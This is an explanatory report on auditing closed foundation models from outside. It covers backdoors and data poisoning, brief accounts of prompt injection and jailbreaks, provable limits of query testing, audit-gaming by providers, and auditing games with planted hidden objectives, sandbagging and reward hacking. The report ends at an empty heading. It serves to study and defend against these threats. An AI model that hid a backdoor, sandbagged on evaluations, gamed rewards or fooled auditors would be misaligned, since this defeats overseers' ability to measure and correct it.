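# Security risks of black-box foundation models and the case for regulating them without access to their internals

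## What a black-box foundation model is and who can see inside it

A foundation model is a large artificial intelligence model that a developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021) introduced the term because such a model is unfinished by itself and serves as a base for other products, such as search engines and coding assistants. Training sets the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, has 175 billion of them. In one common training exercise, a program hides a word in a sentence, the model guesses the word, and the program adjusts the weights to make the right answer more likely. The program repeats this across a huge body of text. That text is the training data, which for some models also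 includes images, code or sound.

Many of the most capable models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights and everyone else uses the model through an interface (often called an API) that accepts inputs and returns outputs. An open-weight model, by contrast, has weights that anyone may download and run. Customers of a closed model usually have black-box access, which lets them send inputs and see outputs but nothing more. *AdaptPrint* (2026), a paper on identifying hosted models from their answers, likewise says that customers generally cannot access the weights or the model's intermediate computations.

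A hypothetical public benefits agency buys access to a closed model through a software supplier and uses it to draft 10,000 decision letters a month. A clerk enters the facts of a claim, the model returns a draft, and the clerk checks it and sends it. Before signing the contract, the agency tried the model on 1,000 old claims and found no serious error. That trial tested the whole system behind the interface that week, which usually includes much more than one model.

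### What sits behind one interface

The product name in the contract can cover several versions of a model. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an update to GPT-5.5 Instant, in both ChatGPT and the API, that changed the style and pacing of its answers but left the name the same.

The model also receives text that the clerk doesn't type. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with that model, distinguishes system messages, developer messages (which the firm building a product attaches to every request) and user messages. OpenAI trains the model to give system messages priority over developer messages, and developer messages priority over user messages. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls this a chain of command. The agency's supplier could therefore add a paragraph about tone, or about what to leave out of a letter, and the clerk might never see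 it. Such instructions can also change quickly. When a new version of GPT-4o turned out to flatter its users, OpenAI withdrew that version and also adjusted the system prompt, the standing instructions, of the one that remained. An outsider can observe either change only as different answers, although OpenAI notes that a system prompt has a weaker effect than further training.

Filters check both what goes into the model and what comes out. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes its safety classifiers as smaller automated AI systems that detect when someone asks the model for a restricted task or when the model produces a harmful output. According to an Anthropic help page, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and material from connected services. A document that a claimant attached could therefore trigger a block even if the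 clerk typed nothing unusual. OpenAI tells users of its API that some requests on cybersecurity or biology get additional checks, depending on the request and the account's recent activity, so two customers who send the same text may get different treatment.

A foundation model service may also include a router, a program that picks a model for each request. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, combined a fast model for most questions with a slower reasoning model for harder ones. Its router chose between them based on the type and complexity of the conversation, and OpenAI kept retraining the router on users' behaviour. Once a user reached a usage limit, smaller versions of the models took over. Administrators can also redirect a whole workspace's reasoning requests to a smaller model, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models limits*. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says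 that automated monitors send suspicious traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cyber tasks, and that legitimate work may occasionally trigger the monitors.

One interface can give access to models from several developers. GitHub's *Auto mode in Copilot Chat available for all users* (2026) describes a setting that routes programmers' questions among models from Anthropic and OpenAI according to availability and difficulty, from a list that GitHub says will change over time. Gateways, companies that resell access to many models through a single connection, add another layer. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) points out that a gateway's customers cannot see which model it selects or what settings it uses. A gateway may also drop part of a long conversation without notice, so the agency could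 get a letter drafted from only the second half of a claimant's file.

Many services also give the model tools, such as web browsing or access to an email account. These tools let the model act outside the conversation and read outside text that can influence it.

Providers differ in how much of this they tell customers. GitHub displays the model's name when the user hovers over an answer. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells programmers where each response records the model that produced it, though Anthropic does not publish the default routing for each model. OpenAI was less open in the autumn of 2025. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that ChatGPT was sending individual emotional or sensitive messages to a stricter model without notifying the user. Switching models between messages can also interfere with outside tests. *AdaptPrint*, for example, assumes that the model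 stays the same during a short run of queries. Where responses do carry a model label, the provider itself supplies it.

### Levels of access

Security researchers have long classified software tests by how much the tester can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) applies this scheme to AI and adds two levels, "de facto white-box" and "outside-the-box". The table below follows the paper's definitions. In it, activations are the intermediate values a model computes between input and output. Gradients measure how the output would shift if an input or a weight changed slightly, so a tester can use them to choose the direction of a change. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model.

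| Access | What the observer gets | What the observer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for chosen inputs | Run test questions; search by hand or by program for inputs that cause failures; try attacks built on other models |
| Grey-box | The same, plus limited internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Use that information to guide the search for failures |
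| De facto white-box | Indirect use of the internals, through a controlled service that prevents copying of the weights | Attack with gradients, study activations, fine-tune the model |
| White-box | The weights, activations and gradients themselves | All of the above, and copy the model |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, deployment details and internal test results | Check how the developer built and tested the model; trace a fault to its source; aim new tests at the gaps |

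Outside-the-box access is independent of white-box access. Someone could have all of a model's weights and know nothing about its training data, or read all of the developer's records without being able to query the model.

Researchers define the levels of access differently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues reserve it for the two white-box levels. Charnock and colleagues also count as black-box access some privileges that ordinary customers don't have, such as using a version of the model without training to refuse harmful requests, or switching off the filters. Readers therefore can't conclude much from a report that testers had "black-box access" unless they also know which version of the model was tested and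 which filters were on.

### Who sees what

A developer can give different people different access to the same model. *Position Paper* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) divides this choice into which part of the model is offered, what people may do with it, and which group receives it. A single model can be a black box to the public, a grey box to an invited tester and a white box to the developer's engineers.

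The benefits agency sees its own inputs, the drafts and whatever the developer has published, which rarely includes much about training data. OpenAI's document on GPT-5 lists publicly available internet material, material from partner organisations, and material that users, trainers and researchers provided or generated. The agency cannot tell from this whether the model learned from superseded benefit rules. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of public disclosure. The average was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier, and training data and training compute were among the most opaque topics. The 2025 edition revised the indicators and added new companies, so the two averages are not directly comparable, but several companies scored in both years fell sharply, including Meta by 29 points and Mistral by 37.

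The agency's supplier may see hardly more than the agency does, because it is itself a customer of the developer.

Outside evaluators, the specialists whom developers invite to test a model, often get black-box access, sometimes together with the model's written reasoning. Charnock and colleagues report that these evaluators typically have days rather than weeks. How far such access can support an audit is disputed. A regulator with no legal power to demand more has roughly the same access as a customer. Where the law does entitle a regulator to something, it may be documents rather than access to the model. Casper and colleagues cite a 2023 United States executive order, since revoked, that required developers of certain foundation models to share test results with the federal government. A regulator can learn from such results only about the tests that the developer ran.

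The developer holds the weights, the training data, the standing instructions, the filter and router settings, and the logs of customer requests. It can compare different versions of the model, or retrain a copy to see what changes. It still cannot simply look up why the model wrote a given sentence.

### Two meanings of "black box"

A foundation model can be a black box in two senses, which people often confuse. A closed model is a black box to outsiders because its developer keeps the internals private, though the developer could release them at any time. Almost any large model is also a black box because its behaviour emerged from training, and even experts with access to every weight struggle to explain it. Open-weight models are black boxes only in this second sense. Bommasani and colleagues were referring to this sense when they wrote that the field lacked a clear understanding of how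 foundation models work and when they fail.

Access to a model's internals cannot guarantee an explanation, but it can provide evidence that queries cannot. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to its user's politics. A tester limited to queries can look for signs of pandering in the answers, but one who can see the model's internal activations can also train a simple classifier to detect from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably has no such information to act on, which is stronger evidence against pandering than any number of unbiased-looking answers. The agency might use the same test for a claimant's nationality. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the methods are imperfect, and nobody has yet done a thorough analysis of this kind for a whole large model.

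### Four groups of risk

The security risks of closed models fall into four groups, which differ mainly in where the evidence lies.

A model can contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. An attacker can plant one by data poisoning, which means adding material to the training data that makes the trained model misbehave. The traces of a backdoor are in the model's weights and training records. If none of the agency's 1,000 trial claims contained the trigger, the trial would have looked normal. Bommasani and colleagues warn that every model adapted from a foundation model inherits its defects, so one planted flaw could spread to many products.

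Other attackers work entirely through the interface. In prompt injection, a claimant could bury an instruction in an uploaded document that tells the model to describe the claim as approved. In a jailbreak, a user can word a request to get around the model's refusals. In distillation, a competitor can send many queries and train its own model on the answers to copy the original's abilities. Outsiders can reproduce many such attacks, but only the provider's logs show how often they happen to real customers.

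The service may change or become unavailable during the contract. Model substitution means serving a different model, or an altered version, from the one the customer was promised. Loss of service can be planned, as when OpenAI retired o3 and GPT-4.5 on the day it updated GPT-5.5 Instant. It can also be sudden. On July 20, 2026, GitHub (2026) reported errors from an upstream provider for GPT 5.3 Codex and said it was rerouting traffic automatically. If a supplier doesn't announce a change, customers have to infer it from the model's answers.

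The last group is failures inside the developer's own operations, such as stolen weights, a badly isolated test, or an internal system with too many permissions. These can harm people who never used the model. *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023) recounts that Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers case by case in 2023, and that the weights leaked online within about a week of the first requests. Querying the model through an interface would not have warned anyone of the leak. Outsiders learn of such failures when the developer reports them or when the damage surfaces.

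### Closed and open-weight models compared

Keeping a model closed has security advantages. A developer that hosts its own model can monitor traffic, suspend abusive accounts, strengthen filters after release and withdraw the model. It can do none of this reliably with open weights. *Public Safety*, an assessment by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200 while preserving its performance. A developer also cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them. Kembery and colleagues add that releasing weights can reduce what anyone knows about a model's use, because the developer can no longer see who uses it or for what.

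Users can also get around a closed model's safeguards with jailbreaks, or by fine-tuning where the interface allows it. NTIA notes that attacks developed on an open model sometimes work against closed ones. Keeping a model closed does, however, give its developer a chance to respond to these attacks.

Withholding a model's weights prevents independent inspection of its internals. Anyone with the skill and hardware can inspect an open-weight model without needing permission or facing a deadline. NTIA considers access to weights necessary for most useful testing but insufficient for the most exhaustive testing, because the weights come without the data and code used to produce them. Many developers of open models keep those private. In the transparency index by Wan and colleagues, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential,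 averaged 30.

Models can also be partly open. Brammer sets out seven levels of access, from a fully closed model through query interfaces and restricted downloads to full release, and concludes that the risk of malicious use rises as access widens, while the risk of entrenching bias goes up and down. Part of this analysis rests on a working group's judgement rather than on measurements. How governments should weigh open and closed models is a separate and contested question.

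If the benefits agency ran an open-weight model on its own servers, claimants' records would stay there and the model version would change only when the agency changed it. But the agency would also have to supply the filters, monitoring and security staff that it now pays the developer to provide.

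## What can be proved about testing a model by queries

The benefits agency tested its model on 1,000 old claims and found no serious error. If the model makes a serious error on a share p of the claims it will meet, one randomly chosen test claim will fail to reveal the fault with probability 1 − p, and n independent test claims will all fail to reveal it with probability (1 − p)^n. When p is small, this is approximately e^(−pn), so the chance of missing the fault depends on its frequency multiplied by the number of tests.

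### Random tests and rare faults

Suppose a fault occurs on one claim in a million, and the agency runs 100,000 random test claims, as many as it handles in ten months. The chance of missing the fault is 0.999999^100,000, or about 90%. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the agency would need about 3 million test claims, as many as it handles in 25 years. The table gives the chance that every test misses the fault.

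| The fault occurs on | 1,000 tests | 100,000 tests | 3 million tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 claim in 1,000 | 37% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1 claim in 100,000 | 99% | 37% | almost 0 |
| 1 claim in a million | 99.9% | 90% | 5% |

The formula also gives an upper bound on the fault rate when a trial finds no errors. Suppose 3,000 random claims produce none. If the true rate were 0.1%, this would happen only about one time in twenty, and at any higher rate it would happen less often. The agency can therefore give 0.1% as a 95% upper bound. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the bound after n error-free claims is roughly 3/n. For the agency's actual trial of 1,000 claims, the bound is 0.3%, so a model that spoiled 30 letters a month could easily have passed.

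Even these modest figures depend on the test claims coming from the same mix as future claims, the model staying the same, and the clerk recognising errors when they appear. Old claims stop being a fair sample of future ones as soon as the benefit rules change.

Random testing is even less likely to find a deliberate trigger. The share p describes ordinary inputs, but an attacker chooses the input. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever a claim contains one particular string of 12 letters and digits. There are nearly 5 billion billion such strings, so a random sample of claims will practically never include the right one, while the attacker can use it every time. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier that approves or refuses loan applications. The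 bank can easily measure the classifier's accuracy on applications held back from training, but such random checks will still miss what it does on rare inputs, including any that the firm has arranged to exploit.

An agency needs far fewer tests if it knows where to look. Suppose the one-in-a-million fault affects only one unusual kind of claim, which makes up 1 in 100,000 claims, and the model gets a tenth of those wrong. If the agency tests 30 claims of that kind, the chance of missing the fault is 0.9^30, or about 4%. Those 30 tests are about as likely to find the fault as 3 million random ones. The difficulty is learning which kind of claim to test. A complaint might point to it, and so might the developer's training records or internal test results, which outsiders can read only with outside-the-box access.

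An auditor can also narrow the search by choosing each query based on earlier answers. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, use this approach to measure the largest difference in how a model treats several groups and to find the kinds of input where the difference is greatest. For a precision of ε, the number of queries grows at worst in proportion to 1/ε, whereas plain random sampling needs on the order of 1/ε². However, their bound also grows with the complexity of the family of models that the audited one belongs to. That factor would probably be enormous for a large language model, so the guarantee is more useful for simple classifiers. Ajarra and Basu also find a trade-off between reliable auditing and confidentiality, since answers that reveal a model's biases may also help someone copy it.

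### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some backdoors are undetectable even to a tester who chooses inputs cleverly rather than at random. In their setting, a dishonest trainer delivers a classifier and keeps a secret key. With the key, the trainer can alter any input slightly so that the classifier gives whatever output the trainer wants. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient procedure can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one appreciably better than by guessing. A procedure is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which excludes trying every possible key.

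Their result for query-only testing assumes the existence of one-way functions, which a computer can calculate quickly but cannot feasibly reverse. Nobody has proved that these functions exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them. If they do exist, every procedure for training a classifier can be backdoored in a way that no efficient tester can detect by queries. Even if the tester could also query a clean copy of the model, it could not find any input on which the two gave different answers. Seeing examples of the attack would not help anyone produce new ones either. If the agency caught one doctored claim, it could block that claim but would be no better able to recognise the next.

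Goldwasser and colleagues prove a narrower result for inspectors who can see inside the model. It rests on a different assumption, that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Cryptographers rely on the same problems for codes meant to withstand quantum computers. If the assumption holds, a trainer can plant a backdoor that stays undetectable even to an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. The proof applies to networks with one hidden layer (a single layer of computation between input and output) trained by a method called random Fourier features, and a similar result covers another type of one-hidden-layer network. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) has since shown that backdoors can also be undetectable to inspectors with full access in a restricted class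 of deeper networks, where even unlimited computing power would barely help the inspector.

Inspecting the weights therefore does not always reveal a backdoor. The theorem about queries covers classifiers trained by any procedure, but the theorems about white-box inspection cover only particular designs that are much simpler than a foundation model. Goldwasser and colleagues call their white-box result a proof of concept, and note that developers usually train a network well beyond its random starting point. These theorems show that a clean test result cannot rule out a backdoor, but they are not evidence that any commercial model contains one. Only experiments on models with planted flaws can show how often testers find the cruder backdoors that attackers may use.

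Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on attackers who install a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned training examples, that is, by pairing certain inputs with bad outputs. Such an attacker relies on the training process to teach the model the rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs. A defender who has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same process and recover the rule, so the attacker cannot use this method to install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights and found no set-up in which the backdoor worked but the defender could not recover the rule.

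This is of little use to the benefits agency, which lacks both the weights and the labelled triggers that Kaneko's defender has. The defender might have got the triggers from adversarial testing or from analysing an earlier attack. The result is also about working out the trigger rule rather than discovering that a backdoor exists, and it doesn't apply to backdoors that an attacker installs by other routes.

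A customer might try to disable a backdoor without finding it, for example by training the model further, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that some backdoors survive this. They also analyse a defence that queries the model on several copies of each input, each with random noise added, and averages the answers so that an attacker's small change to the input has little effect. This defence needs only queries, but it works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's change. A trainer who knows how much noise to expect can plan a larger change.

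### A provider that recognises the test

All of the sampling arithmetic above assumes that the provider gives testers the same answers as everyone else. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. It cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, a public tool for searching the company's advertisements. According to the report, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, repeatedly ran the same searches, and deleted what it found. The regulators' search results improved even though Meta had not introduced systematic screening.

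A provider can do the same with a model by changing a few answers. Suppose an auditor checks whether the agency's model treats citizens and foreign nationals alike, using 200 claims from each group, and allows approval rates to differ by up to 5 percentage points. The model recommends approval for 120 citizens (60%) and 108 foreign nationals (54%), so it should fail. Each changed answer moves one group's rate by half a point. If the provider changes two of the foreign nationals' refusals to approvals, their rate rises to 55% and the model passes. The formula in Godinot and colleagues gives the same minimum, which is the excess gap multiplied by the size of the smaller group: 0.01 × 200 = 2.

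Cheating is even easier when the groups differ in size. If only 40 of the 400 claimants were foreign nationals, changing one answer would move their rate by 2.5 percentage points.

The audit in this example is also too small to reliably detect a one-point difference, even if the provider were honest, because with 200 claims in each group, chance alone typically shifts the measured gap by about 5 points. A larger audit would reduce this noise but would not prevent cheating. With 20,000 claims, the provider would have to change 100 answers, which is still only one in 200.

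Auditors can try to catch such a provider by including canaries, test inputs for which they already know the model's true answer. They might have learned these answers by sending the same inputs through the public interface earlier, as an ordinary customer. If the provider changes m of n answers, and each of k canaries has a chance q of going unrecognised, the auditor catches the manipulation with probability 1 − (1 − qm/n)^k. With two changed answers out of 400, five canaries and q = 0.8, this probability is about 2%.

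Godinot and colleagues propose an oblivious audit, in which the provider knows it is being audited but not which of its answers count.

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large candidate set, say 2,000 claims that resemble the model's real work.
2. The provider runs the model on all 2,000 and stores the answers in a table. It also sends the auditor a digest, a short code computed from the table, which lets the auditor detect any later change.
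3. The auditor secretly picks 400 of the 2,000 claims at random and includes a few canaries among them.
4. The auditor fetches those 400 answers by private information retrieval. For each answer it sends an encrypted request, which the provider's computer combines with the whole table without decrypting it. The auditor can decrypt the result and read the one answer it asked for, but the provider cannot tell which answer that was.
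5. The auditor calculates the gap between the groups and compares the canaries with their known answers.

Retrieving one answer takes less than four seconds, even from an 8-gigabyte table. Compared with an ordinary audit, the provider has more work because it must run the model on the whole candidate set, but the auditor learns no more of the model's answers.

A cheating provider now has to reduce the gap across all 2,000 claims. It also needs a safety margin, since the auditor's random selection may show a larger gap than the full set. Godinot and colleagues estimated the effect by putting figures from three datasets into their formulas. In COMPAS, a collection of United States criminal records, a provider trying to hide half of a racial gap faced a 68% chance of detection in an ordinary audit with 50 canaries, and a 90% chance in an oblivious one. In a set of social media posts where the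 smaller group made up about 8% of the data, the chance rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

How far this improvement holds depends on how cautious the cheating provider is. Godinot and colleagues prove how many changed answers are enough to pass with a chosen probability, but not that fewer would fail. In the COMPAS example, the ordinary audit required 39 changes among 1,389 answers and the oblivious audit 156 among 2,778, so the share of answers changed doubled from 2.8% to 5.6%. It doubled because the cautious provider removed the entire gap rather than half of it. A provider that accepted roughly even odds of failing could remove half the gap with about 78 changes. The share would then be 2.8% again, and the canaries would be no more likely to expose the provider than in an ordinary audit.

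The provider also knows that every claim in the candidate set is part of a test, and the retrieval step doesn't force it to treat its customers the same way. Only canaries from the public interface can check whether it does. The method suits decisions that fall into fixed categories, such as approve or refuse. To apply it to the agency's draft letters, an auditor would first need someone to grade them.

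Ajarra and Basu consider a provider that watches the audit and starts to falsify answers when the auditor's running estimate shows a disparity. Their auditor still reaches a reliable result if the chance of a falsified comparison stays below one half, but a provider has no particular reason to stay within that limit.

### Letting the owner do most of the work

Even an honest audit can take a lot of work, particularly when a person must judge each output. To measure an error rate to within a margin g, an auditor needs on the order of 1/g² random tests, because the uncertainty of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of tests. For a margin of one percentage point (g = 0.01), that is about 10,000 tests. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how the auditor can pass most of this work to the model's owner without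 having to trust the owner. The method uses interactive proofs, in which a party with few resources checks the claims of a more powerful party by questioning it.

The simplest version takes one round. Suppose the owner claims a serious error rate of 2%. The auditor names 10,000 test inputs, and the owner runs the model on them, judges every letter and returns 10,000 verdicts. The auditor checks that 2% of the verdicts report a serious error, then picks about 100 of the inputs at random and judges those letters itself. If the true rate is 3%, the owner must have marked about 100 bad letters as good to report 2%, so about 1% of the verdicts are false. A hundred spot-checks have a 63% chance of finding at least one false verdict, and 300 have a 95% chance, as the rule of three predicts.

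In general, the auditor evaluates on the order of 1/g outputs and the owner 1/g². Strictly, g is the difference between the error the auditor will tolerate in an honest claim and the error it must catch. Couteau and colleagues prove that no such procedure can reduce these numbers by more than a constant factor. If a caseworker needs ten minutes to judge a letter, the owner's work takes about 1,700 hours and the auditor's about 17, or 50 if the auditor wants the 300 spot-checks.

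If the claim concerns real people, the auditor must still collect about 10,000 real cases as inputs. Couteau and colleagues prove that interaction can't reduce the order of that number unless the rate is close to 0 or 1. With computer-generated cases, the auditor needs to produce only about 100. Many auditors can share one test set if the parties first fix the model and the audit rules, then generate the cases from a later public random value, such as a lottery draw. The owner runs its 10,000 evaluations once, and each auditor adds its own spot-checks.

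A result on generated cases holds only for the population that the generator produces. If the probability of any event differs by at most τ between the generated and real populations, the true error rate may differ from the certified one by a further τ. The possible difference is much larger for small groups. If a group makes up 2% of generated claims and τ is only half a percentage point, the group's real error rate could differ from its generated one by as much as 67 percentage points under the bound in Couteau and colleagues. An auditor could study a rare group with less effort by generating cases from that group directly, but would still need separate evidence that those cases were realistic.

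Another obstacle is that the owner and the auditor may disagree about whether an error in a letter is serious. The procedure that Couteau and colleagues offer for this case works only if g is more than twice the average disagreement. For a margin of one point, the two sides would have to disagree on fewer than one letter in 200. If they disagreed on four letters in 1,000, the auditor would need on the order of 2,500 evaluations instead of 100. The method is therefore much better suited to clear-cut errors, such as a wrong payment amount, than to judgements about tone or harm.

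Closed models raise a more basic problem because the auditor's spot-checks go to the owner's own servers. The mathematics assumes that these checks reach the same fixed model that the owner evaluated. An owner that used a specially prepared model for the whole audit, including the spot-checks, would pass. Couteau and colleagues accept that their framework does not cover an owner who can change the model after learning the test set.

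### Proofs about a hidden model

Cryptography can tie the owner to one model. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurance company that wants to keep its claims model secret. The company first publishes a commitment, a code that conceals the model but prevents the company from later passing off a different one as the original. It then proves to an auditor that the committed model reaches, say, 95% accuracy on a given test set. After approval, the company can attach a proof to each decision showing that the committed model produced it from that customer's data.

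Such a proof certifies that a particular calculation took place as stated. If the agency's provider supplied one with every letter, the provider could not secretly substitute a cheaper model. The agency could check the proofs without the weights.

Proofs for large models still take a long time to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, a 2026 paper, reports that an existing system called zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model with about 7 billion weights. Checking the proof took 2.36 seconds. If each of the agency's letters needed one such proof, a month's 10,000 letters would take about 45 days on the same equipment. The paper's own, lighter method produces and checks proofs in milliseconds, but the proofs are larger, at about 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes, and include some of the model's weights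 and intermediate values. Customers willing to trust the chip's manufacturer could instead use secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor.

Proofs of training, which would show that a developer trained a model in a stated way, are further from practical use. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) benchmarks operations at the dimensions of models with 125 million to 13 billion weights, using artificial data. It adds up the times measured for separate operations and does not time a proof for a complete training run. GPT-3 has more than 13 times as many weights as the largest of these models.

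A correctly computed test result can still mislead, even if proving it takes little compute. Luck and colleagues show that a model can pass a cryptographically sound certification on test data its provider already knew and still perform far worse on new data of the same kind. They propose testing on fresh data independent of both the model and its training, so the provider should commit to the model before the auditor draws the test cases. Even then, a valid proof that a model made no errors on 3,000 fresh claims supports only an upper bound of about 0.1% on its error rate, and it gives no useful evidence about a trigger that none of the claims contained.

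A proof of training might not rule out a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that it would also have to certify the random numbers used in training, because a dishonest trainer could plant a backdoor by tampering with those alone. Such a proof would help only if the customer and the trainer had agreed on a training method in advance. Customers of foundation models normally buy the developer's expertise along with its computing power, so they have no agreed method to check the training against.

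The proof also covers only the parts of the service that the provider includes in it. The agency might have proof that the committed model wrote a letter, yet not know what standing instructions shaped the letter or whether a filter removed a paragraph afterwards.

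## Experiments on models with planted flaws

The proofs about backdoors set limits that apply to every tester. Researchers use auditing games to measure how often a competent team finds an ordinary flaw, which the proofs cannot show. In these games, a red team plants a flaw in a model, and a blue team that hasn't been told what the flaw is has to find it within a set time and with a set level of access.

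When an auditor finds nothing wrong with a commercial model, nobody can tell whether the model is sound or the auditor missed something. In an auditing game, the organisers know which flaws they planted, so they can count the flaws that the auditors found, the flaws they missed and the sound models they wrongly flagged. They can also give the auditors more access to the same model and see whether it helps. The benefits agency could test its clerks the same way, by slipping 50 letters with known errors into a month's pile and counting how many the clerks send back.

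### Blind audits of language models

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an early game of this kind. The model had a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training without doing what the developer wanted. Three of the four teams that investigated it found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that direct questions in that study had a 0% success rate under realistic conditions, although tools that examine the model's internals could recover the objective. The result is weak evidence of how much access matters, because the study had only one model and four teams, and a team can also fail through bad luck or lack of skill.

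That game had no sound models as decoys, so a team could not lose by being too suspicious. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) added decoys in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means performing worse on a test than the model can, which could lead a regulator to underestimate a dangerous ability. The red team, at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, prepared five models. Two sandbagged on some tests. The other three were sound but had odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, that did not affect their scores.

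The blue team had three or four people and 160 person-hours for the first phase. They could read transcripts, question the models and examine activations, but could not train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging the three that were not sandbagging. In a second phase, with another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune, they classified two of the five correctly, still below the 2.5 expected on average from random guessing.

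In the first phase, the activations gave the blue team useful evidence that it had trouble interpreting. Classifiers for detecting deception from the activations correctly flagged one sandbagging model. But they also responded to harmless behaviors in the decoys, and the team relied too heavily on transcripts and prompting instead. Taylor and colleagues still judged these classifiers significantly more effective than the black-box methods.

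Fine-tuning was better at removing the sandbagging than at identifying it. After training on a single correctly answered test question, every sandbagging model performed at its full ability. Some models that were not sandbagging also improved, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer that only wants to know how capable its model is can use this method without resolving that uncertainty, but an outside evaluator usually cannot use it because outsiders often get access only to the interface, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out.

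Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that one blue team and a handful of models are too few to estimate a detection rate reliably. In a practice round with simpler models, black-box methods mostly worked but missed one sandbagging model.

To get more data, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, a model that can use tools and carry out a task over many steps. An agent can repeat an audit without remembering the previous answer. The researchers built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or passing off fake solutions to programming problems as real ones. The main experiments used versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta with 70 billion weights. After each investigation the agent submitted ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described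 the hidden behaviour. The agent made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools, so each percentage below for a single tool is based on 896 runs.

| What the agent could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat, including control of the standing instructions | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus records of test conversations from an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus one of three special ways of prompting | 34.5% to 35.0% |
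| Chat, plus one of the same three with a second model writing many varied prompts | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a white-box tool that alters activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The best results came from black-box tools. Taken together, the white-box tools did about as well as chat alone. They raised the success rate by about 7 percentage points in one group of models, made little difference in another, and lowered it by about 4 points in each of the remaining two. All four groups had the same 14 behaviours, but the builders had trained each group differently.

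Extra information can mislead an auditing agent that can't interpret it correctly. The tool meant to make models more honest often led them to admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on these false leads. In other cases the agent misread the evidence it had. For example, one model grew steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agent took this for ordinary flattery even though the test records described it directly.

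White-box tools helped with some behaviours. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a specific law came up. In one group, the agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 of 16 with a tool that breaks activations down into recognisable concepts, and 15 of 16 with the best black-box tools. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that tool design may matter less as agents become more capable, so a stronger agent might get more out of the same internal data.

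The tools that did best also had more access than "black-box" suggests. They can make the model continue raw text outside the usual chat format, start its answer with chosen words, or write the user's next message. A clerk who types into a supplier's form can do none of this. The clerk's access is closer to that in the first row of the table, but even there the agent could write its own standing instructions. The scoring was also lenient, with no penalty for nine wrong guesses. In the sandbagging game, the blue team lost partly because wrong accusations counted against it.

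### A medical audit by queries alone

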